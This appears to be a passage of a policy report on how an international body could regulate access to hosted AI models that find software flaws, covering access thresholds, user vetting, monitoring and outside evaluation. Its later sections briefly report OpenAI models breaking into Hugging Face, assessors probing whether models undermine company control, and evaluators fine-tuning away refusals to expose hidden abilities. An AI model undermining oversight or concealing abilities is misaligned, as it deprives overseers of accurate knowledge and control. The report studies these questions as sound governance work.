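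None of the proposals fully meets the definition. The closest combination would be a Collaborative that could approve users of other companies' models, a separate body to set the rules, and a promise by the producer states to respect the Collaborative's approvals. Most of the design for the two bodies exists on paper, but the promise is missing, and without it they would have little power in a dispute like the one in June 2026.

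Some critics would oppose the combination even if states could build it. The Institute for Law & AI cites an argument by Howard that central control over frontier systems would benefit already powerful companies and criminals willing to steal models. The concern about companies is real, because an established developer can bear the cost of new duties more easily than a small rival. Theft is a weaker objection to hosted access, because approving more users does not require more copies of the weights.

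### When regulated access does best

A simple calculation shows how the three models compare. Suppose a share *p* of the people and organisations that apply to use the flaw-finding model are harmful. Each legitimate user produces a benefit *B* and each harmful user causes a harm *H*, measured in the same units. A regulator wrongly refuses a share *a* of the legitimate applicants and wrongly admits a share *b* of the harmful ones. The average value per applicant is then

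(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*B* − *pbH*.

The first part is the benefit from the legitimate applicants whom the regulator admits, and the second is the harm from attackers who get through. Under unrestricted access nobody is refused, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Perfect denial has a value of 0, because nobody benefits and nobody does harm.

Suppose one applicant in a thousand is harmful and *B* equals 1. The regulator refuses 20 per cent of legitimate applicants and admits 10 per cent of harmful ones. Out of a million applicants, it admits 799,200 legitimate users and 100 attackers. The outcome depends on how much harm each attacker can do.

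| Harm from each harmful user (*H*) | Unrestricted access | Regulated access | Perfect denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **0.90** | 0.79 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | **0.70** | 0 |
| 10,000 | −9.00 | −0.20 | **0** |

When an attacker does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate user does good, unrestricted access is the best model, because attackers are too rare to justify turning away a fifth of the legitimate applicants. At 1,000 times, regulated access is best, because it keeps most of its value while unrestricted access loses all of its value. At 10,000 times, strict capability control is best, because even the few attackers who deceive the regulator do more harm than all the legitimate users do good.

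Regulated access does best when

(1 − *p*)*aB* / (*p*(1 − *b*)) < *H* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*B* / (*pb*).

With these numbers, regulated access is the best policy only if *H* is between about 220 and 8,000. The range narrows quickly if the regulator gets worse. If it admits half of the harmful applicants instead of a tenth, the range is about 400 to 1,600. If it still admits only a tenth of them but refuses 80 per cent of legitimate applicants, the range is about 890 to 2,000. The range disappears when *a* and *b* add up to 1, as they do if the regulator chooses applicants at random. Regulated access can therefore be the best policy only if the regulator can tell legitimate applicants from harmful ones better than chance.

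All these numbers are invented. Nobody knows what share of applicants for a frontier model would be harmful, and the harm might come from one catastrophe instead of many ordinary attacks. A government might reasonably give a small chance of catastrophe more weight than it gets in an average. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the regulator and any damage a system does without a harmful user, as in UK AISI's test in July.

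*H* should include only the harm that access adds. If an attacker can do the same damage with a downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, refusing that attacker an account for an equally capable hosted model would not prevent that damage. The benefit should also include only what access adds, since the utility could download Kimi too. As open models improve, both numbers shrink for any given hosted model, and a regulator's wrongful refusals become harder to justify.

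Denial is never perfect either. If 2 per cent of would-be attackers obtained the forbidden model anyway, by stealing it or training their own version, denial would have a value of −0.20 with *H* at 10,000, the same as regulated access. When the harm is very large, even a little leakage can therefore cancel the advantage of a ban. This does not settle the comparison, because theft could also add to the number of attackers under regulated access.

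The calculation also does not show that the regulator must be multinational. Anthropic might make fewer mistakes than an international body because it knows its model better, and a national government might use secret intelligence to recognise attackers. An international body might be better at vetting foreign applicants if their governments helped it check whether a utility was genuine.

The stronger argument for having several states decide is that a single state may give too little weight to benefits abroad. Suppose the United States gave a benefit to a foreign user only a tenth of the weight it gave to the harm. With the same error rates, it would refuse all foreign applicants once *H* exceeded about 800, although admitting them would be worthwhile overall up to about 8,000. The Dutch government would have reason to object, and a vote would let it do so. But a member state that wants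 the model for its own utilities, and expects most attacks to fall on other countries, may use its vote to support applicants whom the body ought to refuse.

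## How the conditions of access could be set

Member states would find it harder to get an unsuitable applicant approved if the oversight body had to apply written conditions and give reasons for any exception. Before judging applications, the body would have to decide which AI systems its rules cover and how strict to be with each. It would also need conditions for users and a way to change the rules as models improve.

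### Which systems to cover

Most existing rules and proposals start with a threshold for training compute. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed generally set lower thresholds than national laws do. A draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil sets its lowest threshold at 10²¹ operations. Tolga Bilge's draft would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ operations and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

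| Rule or proposal | Threshold (operations) | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | International regulation | Proposal |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | Development only in a joint laboratory | Proposal |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Minimum safety standards | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | In force |
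| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| Stauffacher | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, plus a test of capability | Binding rules on extreme risks | Proposal |

Compute becomes a worse guide to capability as training grows more efficient, but estimates of the pace vary widely. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a halving of the compute needed every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the institute behind the draft agreement on superintelligence, estimates about 60. Much of the gain may come from better training data. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can save even more. DistilBERT, distilled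 from the language model BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability for about 3 per cent of the compute.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a threshold meant to cover models with that ability must fall from *F* to *F*/*g*ᵗ over *t* years. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ if *g* is 2.8, to 10²³ if it is 10, and to about 3 × 10²¹ if it is 60.

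The compute that developers use to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass the European Union's threshold within months. France and Germany had already pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about preventing catastrophically dangerous models, argues that thresholds must come down. These positions are compatible because a threshold has to rise over time if it is meant to pick out the leading developers, but fall if it is meant to catch a particular dangerous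 ability. A body that controls access to flaw-finding models needs a threshold that falls over time.

Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and letting a finished model compute for longer on each task. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Longer computation during use takes no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ by making repeated attempts or reasoning for longer. None of the European, American and British thresholds that Ansari compares takes this into account.

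A capability evaluation can catch such models because it measures the dangerous ability directly, but someone has to set the threshold. Kimi K3, for example, crossed the simulated network in one run out of ten. A rule covering any model that succeeded once would include it, while a rule requiring success in half the runs would exclude it but still cover the two best closed models. The result also depends on how long testers let the model work and what they are allowed to do with it. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) therefore calls on developers to test each form of access separately, from chat windows to fine-tuning and open weights.

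Such tests need skilled staff. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

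The body could use compute as a first filter and base its decision on evaluations. Every model above a low threshold, say 10²⁴ operations, would take a short automated test, and only those that did well would need a full evaluation. Dozens of models had already passed that level by mid-2025, so even the short tests would be a lot of work. A developer could rebut the result with evidence that its model was harmless. Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio have backed a rebuttal mechanism for the European threshold. The body should also be able to test models below the threshold, or it would miss small, efficient models.

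### How strict to be with each system

Toh and Jain offer a detailed scheme for grading systems in three tiers, which they name after what people would use the systems for.

| | Tier 1: Learning | Tier 2: Exploration | Tier 3: Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teaching and AI literacy | Research, development and experiments | The most capable and consequential work |
| Users | Anyone, anonymously | Registered users, with more checks as capability rises | Vetted organisations with an approved purpose |
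| Weights | Public | Public or restricted, depending on the system | Not public |
| Records | None required | Identity and use | Identity, full logs and the system's origin |

A regulator would rate each system on four axes. For capability (*C*), training compute sets a minimum, and evaluations of dangerous abilities should count most at the border of Tier 3. Autonomy (*A*) runs from level 0, a system that only answers prompts, to level 4, a system that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. Level 3 covers systems that work for long periods with authority to act in the outside world, and this rating already moves a system towards the top tier. Domain consequence (*D*) is how much harm a mistake could do in the system's field, such as biology or power supply. The last axis (*S*) combines the developer's declared purpose with the evidence that the system is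 safe.

Each axis gives a tier of 1, 2 or 3, and the system receives the highest:

*T* = max{*T*₁(*C*), *T*₂(*A*), *T*₃(*D*), *T*₄(*S*)}.

A developer therefore cannot get a strong hacking model into a lower tier by calling it a teaching tool. But the rule can be too strict. Suppose a small, weak model schedules the pumps in a waterworks by itself. Its field and autonomy would place it in Tier 3, alongside the flaw-finding model, so its weights could not be public. It needs careful supervision where it runs, but keeping its weights private would protect hardly anybody.

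Toh and Jain also give a formula for *B*, the widest permissible access:

*B* = max{*X* : *R*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *K*(*X*, *S*)) ≤ *R*max}.

Access should be as wide as possible while the expected harm stays within what the regulator will tolerate. The controls weaken as access widens.

The formulas leave the hardest decisions to judgement. Toh and Jain give no values for *R*max or the capability ceiling, and they do not specify the functions that turn each axis into a tier. They also do not explain how a regulator should weigh a worrying purpose against good evidence of safety when both are part of *S*. Unlike the earlier comparison of the three models, the limit on access ignores benefits. If an AI model slightly exceeded the tolerated risk, the regulator would have to narrow access even if thousands of waterworks needed it.

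No variable represents the user, either. *X* measures how widely a system is available, so the body would need separate rules to distinguish the utility from an attacker.

### Who may use a covered system, and for what

Kembery and Reed suggest drawing up a table of user groups and forms of access, and stating in advance when each group would gain or lose each form. They objected in 2024 that OpenAI's safety framework reserved dangerous models for trusted parties without defining who counted as trusted. Developers have since set up working application procedures. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber grew to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes further tiers for people who do more to prove that they are defenders. An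 international body could borrow much of this system.

The applicant should first show that it needs the covered system. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, anyone can use the company's generally available models to look for flaws in their own source code, but filters may interrupt attempts to confirm that a flaw is exploitable. A software maker may therefore need no special approval for much of its work. A utility has a stronger case because it usually does not have the source code of the controllers it bought. Proving need should take little effort, since a rural water utility may have nobody to write a long application. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, counts such utilities among the most vulnerable operators of American infrastructure.

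Security requirements create a similar problem. The body would want to be sure that nobody could steal or share an approved account, but the organisations that most need help often have the weakest security. The body could approve a regional support team that works for many small utilities, which would also leave fewer accounts to protect. In October, Anthropic launched a programme that provides frontier models and on-site engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks (Anthropic, 2026).

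The conditions could divide uses into those open to everyone, those open only to approved users, and those forbidden to all. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes a similar division for biological questions, with a narrow exception for researchers who test the safeguards. It also warns that checking a person's identity does not establish their intent. Some uses should therefore stay forbidden even to approved users. In a letter to one approved customer, Anthropic (2026) explained that its programme lifts blocks only on work that could serve either attack or defence, and still blocks ransomware development and bulk data theft.

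Users should have the narrowest form of access that lets them do their work. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three forms in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Black-box access lets a person send requests and see the answers, grey-box access includes some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes everything, even the weights. They wrote for outside evaluators, some of whom need to see inside a model. A utility needs only black-box access, but their principles of least privilege and time limits apply to utilities too.

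A secure workspace could restrict what users take out of it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes research environments for dangerous biological data, in which the operator approves people and projects, monitors their work and checks results before release. In a similar workspace for software flaws, the model could build an attack to prove that a flaw is real, and the utility would receive only a description of the flaw and a repair. An attacker who gained access would obtain less, though a skilled one could still rebuild the attack from the description. Checking results before release would also delay repairs.

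Approved users should be required to report each flaw to the equipment's maker, because other utilities use the same controllers, and to report suspected account theft at once. An international body would need to keep records of use, as Anthropic does. Together, these records would describe the weaknesses of waterworks in many countries, so the body would have to guard them as carefully as the model.

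Heavy liability can deter honest applicants. OpenAI's terms require most approved customers to cover third parties' losses if anyone uses their credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. A small utility might decide not to apply for access, and it would not appear in any record of refusals.

Approval should expire, perhaps after a year, and renewal should require only a short form if nothing important has changed. Each approval should cover a tier of systems instead of a named model, because developers replace models within months. Someone who loses access needs a quicker remedy than someone who never had it. The body could suspend a suspicious account immediately, but the suspension would lapse after a few days unless a panel confirmed it. A refused applicant should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to people who took no part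 in the first decision.

### Conditions on the user's state

Besides setting conditions on the applicant's own conduct, the body could require the applicant's government to confirm that the organisation is genuine, make misuse a crime, help investigate it and accept inspections. OpenAI already combines the two kinds of condition in its programme for governments. Its terms limit access to approved users doing authorised defensive work. That work must be for an approved government mission, a government's own systems or protected infrastructure that a government has validated.

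A government can tell a real water utility from a shell company more easily than an office abroad can, so having it confirm applicants' identities should reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. But a state's failure to meet one condition could shut out every hospital and utility on its territory, however careful they are. A government could also withhold its confirmation from a city run by the opposition, or give it to a front for its own spies.

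The oversight body should fully exclude only states that actively help attackers. If a government is slow or poorly equipped, the body could accept other evidence, such as a site visit or confirmation from an equipment maker. A utility should also be able to apply directly if its government refuses to forward the application.

### Who writes the rules

Developers could write the rules fastest and keep test results and known weaknesses secret. But they gain from admitting paying customers, and established developers may favour conditions that smaller rivals cannot meet. Applicants would depend on the developer's goodwill, as they did in the early months of Project Glasswing.

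Independent experts would have less to gain from the conditions they set. Toh and Jain would give the task to national AI safety institutes and an international standards body, which would publish the criteria for each tier and the evidence required. Experts with security clearance could study dangerous test results without sharing them with every government. But many of the experts would come from the few countries with frontier developers, and technical knowledge does not entitle them to decide how much risk other countries should accept.

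Member states have a better claim to make that decision. A vote would give dependent states a say, but it would be slow, and secret test results would be harder to protect if every delegation saw them. States would also pursue their commercial interests, as France and Germany did over the European threshold.

Member states could vote on how much risk to tolerate and what rights applicants have, and experts would turn those decisions into thresholds and tests. Developers would supply evidence and could comment on drafts, but would have no vote.

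Thresholds need revision far more often than states can negotiate treaties. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft, states would review the threshold at least once a year. Heim and Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a threshold will be ten times too high after a year but only about 1.5 times too high after two months.

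A framework convention would make the conditions of access easier to set. States first agree on general duties and later add detailed protocols, as they did under the UN climate convention. Villalobos and Maas warn that such a convention for AI could be too broad, and recommend listing the protocols at the start with dates for negotiating them. A protocol normally needs ratification too, so the access thresholds would be better placed in a technical annex. Experts could amend the annex, and each change would take effect after 30 days unless a set majority of states objected.

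Even the power to revise the threshold easily might not be enough to keep it current. The European Commission can revise its threshold without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to replacing a figure based on 2023 technology. The treaty could instead make revision the default, so that the threshold would fall by a fixed factor every six months unless the experts published reasons for keeping it.

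### The water utility's application

Suppose such a body exists and the utility applies to use a hosted flaw-finding model. The details below are invented, but each follows from the conditions above.

| Step | What the utility or the body does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The model passes the compute filter, and evaluators find that it can attack company networks unaided | The rules cover it |
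| Tier | The model's capability alone puts it in Tier 3 | Only vetted organisations may use it |
| Need | The utility lists its controllers and shows that it has no source code for them | Accepted |
| Security | Its own staff cannot meet the standard, so a regional support team will run the sessions | Accepted, with the team as account holder |
| Permitted use | It asks to find and confirm flaws in spare controllers on a test bench | Approved, but not for live pumps or other networks |
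| Form of access | It asks for a programming interface | Hosted access in a secure workspace, without fine-tuning |
| Duties | It agrees to logging and to reporting flaws to the makers | Accepted |
| State | The national cybersecurity agency confirms that the utility is genuine | Accepted |
| Duration and appeal | The body decides within ten working days | Approval for one year, with a right of appeal |

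Without the support team, the utility would have failed on security, and the body would have wrongly refused a legitimate user for being short of staff. If the body wrongly admits someone, it will most likely be an impostor posing as a utility, whom the national agency should notice, or a thief using the team's account. A stolen team account would be more dangerous than a stolen utility account because the team works for many utilities, so the body should give the team separate permissions for each one.

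Approval would not by itself make the water supply safer. Anthropic acknowledged in October that Project Glasswing had found many flaws without yet reducing the risk enough. The body could ask for a repair plan, but refusing everyone without one would turn away the utilities that most needed help.

#### A military applicant

Now suppose an army engineering unit runs the waterworks. It can easily prove its identity, its security is excellent, and it has a real need for access. But it might keep the flaws it finds in the controllers and use them against another country's waterworks, which may have the same controllers.

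Excluding all military users would prevent that wrongful admission, but it would also wrongly refuse army hospitals and units that only want to protect their own water. Armies in producer states could probably get a similar model from their own developers, so the rule would mainly restrict the armies of dependent states.

A rule based on use would refuse fewer legitimate applicants. The unit could have the same access as the civilian utility if it reported every flaw to the maker and accepted the same logs. These conditions would deter a unit that wanted to hoard flaws, since a flaw loses most of its value once users install the repair. They might also deter an honest army that did not want foreigners to read its logs. An army could still attack other countries before they installed the repair, so the body would wrongly admit more military attackers than it would under a total ban.

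#### A state that refuses inspection

Suppose instead that the applicant is the original civilian utility, but its government won't let the body's inspectors into the country. If the body rejects every applicant from that country, it keeps out attackers there but also all the legitimate users. If it doesn't hold the government's refusal against applicants, it can still admit the legitimate users, but it loses its best means of detecting a front company.

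The body could offer narrower access by letting an approved support team abroad test a controller identical to the utility's and send back a repair, without giving anyone in the country an account. More legitimate users would get help, and an impostor would get a repair instead of a tool for finding more flaws. The utility would still be worse off than one in a cooperative state, because the team could not examine how the utility's network is set up. Without inspections, the body's ability to check compliance would depend largely on the provider's logs.

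#### An equal open-weight model

Finally, suppose that an open-weight model with the same hacking ability is already public, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was by the time UK AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5. The same mistakes by the body would matter less, because attackers and utilities could both download the open model instead. But a utility that could not afford the machines or staff to run it would lose more from a refusal than an attacker would.

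The body should then relax its conditions for the hosted model, perhaps to registration and logging. Toh and Jain's formula would keep the model in Tier 3, because it depends only on what the system can do, not on what people can get elsewhere. The experts would need to compare each covered system with the best open one at every review. They should be careful about declaring two models equal based on a few simulated networks. A careless developer could also loosen the rules for everyone by publishing a strong model, although by then strict rules for the hosted model would protect very little.

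How quickly the body decides each application therefore matters. UK AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If the body took two months to approve the utility, the utility would lose between a quarter and a half of its head start over attackers with open models before it ran its first search.

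## How the conditions could be enforced

Approval places duties on others besides the water utility's staff. The support team that runs the utility's sessions has agreed to test only the spare controllers. The developer has to keep the service running and logged, and the state where the model runs has to allow the developer to do so. Other people may have a comparable model without having agreed to any conditions. The oversight body would have far more influence over some of these parties than over others.

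### Approved users

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can record who sent it, what the model answered and which tools the model used. Filters can block a forbidden request immediately. Slower checks can look for patterns across weeks of use, such as an account that keeps asking about equipment its owner does not have. The provider can also cap an account's daily use, restrict the account to particular devices, or require a person's approval before the model acts on a live system. These limits matter most if someone steals an account, because they restrict what the thief can do before anyone notices.

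The approved purpose is to look for flaws, so legitimate work resembles an attack. Suppose the body has approved 10,000 accounts and attackers control ten of them. Each month a monitor flags 90 per cent of the attackers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag nine attackers and about 100 legitimate users. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would cut off about eleven legitimate users for each attacker. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the monitor would still flag about ten legitimate users. These invented figures suggest that a flag should normally lead to tighter limits and a quick human review. The provider could reserve immediate suspension for signs of an attack in progress.

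Even a good monitor may react too late. Anthropic caught the 2025 spying campaign on its own service, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. An attacker whose account is closed still knows about any flaws the model has found. The body could identify those flaws from the logs and warn the makers of the affected equipment and every approved utility that uses it.

Anyone who read the same logs could learn how the utility's network is built, so monitoring conflicts with privacy. As a compromise, the provider could keep the full logs in encrypted form and give the body only alerts and totals. The body would need a panel's permission to open the log of a session, and would have to notify the user's government.

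Under that compromise, the body would depend on the provider to report rule-breaking by its own paying customers. The body could check the provider by reviewing sessions at random. If 1 per cent of sessions broke the rules, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The body would therefore probably catch a provider that routinely ignored breaches, but it would almost certainly miss a lone attacker.

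State secrets are harder to accommodate. A government may refuse to let foreigners read any record of how its army's waterworks operate. The body could let the logs stay in that country or use reviewers the government has cleared, but either concession would make it easier for the state to hide misuse by its own agencies. If the body and the government cannot agree, the body has to either allow access without monitoring or refuse it.

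### Developers

A developer would have to give the body honest test results and complete logs, keep its safeguards working, and serve every approved user. The body would soon hear about a refusal to serve, because the user would complain. It would have much more trouble discovering that a model can do more than the developer declared, or that a safeguard has stopped working.

#### Three levels of access for evaluators

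How much outside evaluators can discover depends on what the developer lets them see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combines model access and information into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
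|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with filters off and the model's written reasoning visible | Minimal information, such as the topics left out of training and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and models with low risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune the model and see some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next token | Substantial information, such as how the developer ran its own tests | Large increases in capability |
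| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal state, and fine-tune it towards goals they choose | Comprehensive information, including full test reports and details of how the safeguards work | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

If the flaw-finding model refuses to write an attack, evaluators with AL1 access may be unable to tell whether it lacks the skill or has only learned to refuse. With AL2 access, they can train the refusals away and try again. AL3 access lets them search the model's internal workings for abilities they would miss by asking questions.

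Deeper access also gives evaluators more to steal or leak. They could use token probabilities to work out a model's size and design, or misuse a version without safeguards for a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators a restricted interface, and using temporary accounts and secure rooms. Hurel and colleagues list similar precautions, but they considered only private evaluators and independent researchers. An international inspector might also be working for a national intelligence service, which is a reason to use mixed teams and keep the weights on the developer's servers.

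Evaluators can lack time as well as access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With less than about three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. But if testing takes longer, the developer may change the model before releasing it. The body would therefore need a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that inspectors could check that the model in service is the one they tested.

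Tests of a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, where the trouble arose much earlier in development than outside evaluators usually see. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but the example is strong.

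#### METR's access at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

In October, Anthropic gave a METR team what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. Sizov's Ukrainian-language report (2026) quotes the terms. Six people received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. It gave up any right to veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in set categories, including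 customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

An assessment published in November tested this independence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, with about fifteen interviews. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR published this conclusion freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

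According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. This power was broader than the one in the October terms, perhaps because the work had begun in August.

METR was still able to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers can see the disagreement but have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

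#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower programme on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

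Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

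Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the assessors' right to explain their own limits an essential part of the agreement. A reader who knows what the assessors could not see is less likely to mistake their silence for approval.

Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen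 the relationships.

#### What an international inspectorate would need

Neither company has given up the power to end its arrangement. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection about authority is harder to answer than the one about social ties. METR has itself disclosed those ties, and its public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that they don't make it compliant.

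| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | An international inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | The company's decision | Agreements with the company | A treaty and national law |
| Scope | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Separate agreed projects | Every covered model, including internal use |
| Talking to employees | The company encourages it | Restricted, and not open to every assessor | Private interviews and protection for whistleblowers |
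| Publication | No veto, but redactions | Redactions and possible delays | A public summary, with the evidence open to cleared officials |
| After a serious finding | The company decides | The company decides | The body can order changes or suspend the service |

Officials abroad currently have little power to see the evidence. The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company and acknowledged that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify not publishing the material but did not rule out sharing it confidentially, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

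Foreign regulators also need developers' goodwill to test models. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. In December a minister stressed the institute's "strong relationships" with developers and said it continued to test the most capable models before deployment, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). An inspectorate would need a legal right of access to models for cases where its relationship with a developer was bad.

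It would also need many more people. METR's assessment of one broad question at one company took about 27 person-weeks. Examining five such questions at each of ten developers twice a year would require about 60 full-time assessors, plus lawyers, translators and security staff. The European Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff.

Even with more staff, an inspectorate could not yet audit every risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could check. An inspectorate for access could start with what is easier to verify, such as whether the logs are complete, the filters are switched on and the approved users are getting the service.

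An inspectorate would attract attackers as well. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its access keys in March and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, someone probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive. An international body holding evidence from every frontier developer would be a far more valuable target, so it should leave most of that evidence on the developers' premises.

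### The state where the model runs

A member state with large data centres would have to declare them, admit inspectors and require its companies to follow the body's decisions. The most serious breach it could hide would be training a covered model in an undeclared data centre, because the body could not set conditions for a model it did not know about.

#### Records of chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide register that tracks each advanced AI chip from the factory to its user, along with checks on buyers and on the chips' locations after sale. If a manufacturer had sold 100,000 chips and inspectors could find only 95,000, they would know from the register that 5,000 were missing and who had last owned them.

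The missing chips would also give inspectors an upper estimate of how much hidden training was possible. If *N* chips each perform *r* useful operations a second for *t* seconds, the training compute is

*C* = *N* × *r* × *t*.

In the best-documented smuggling case, an American network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 chips and newer H200s. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, that sum would buy roughly 5,000 chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for systemic risk, in about two months and 10²⁶ in about 19 months. A single smuggling ring could therefore supply a dangerous project, though probably not one that could keep up with the frontier.

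A register meant to cover five million chips could be 99.9 per cent complete and still miss 5,000. Smugglers have falsified shipping papers to hide where chips were going, according to Gomes, so inspectors would have to visit data centres as well as read documents. Gomes cites researchers who expect people to respond to chip controls by renting computing power abroad or using larger numbers of weaker chips.

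#### Chips that report on their own use

A chip could also produce evidence of what its owner has done with it. The manufacturer would seal a secret key inside the chip, and the chip would use the key to sign a record of its work, such as the number of operations or a fingerprint of the program. Inspectors would check the signature with a matching public key, and the check would fail if the owner had altered the record. They would not need to see the training data or the finished model.

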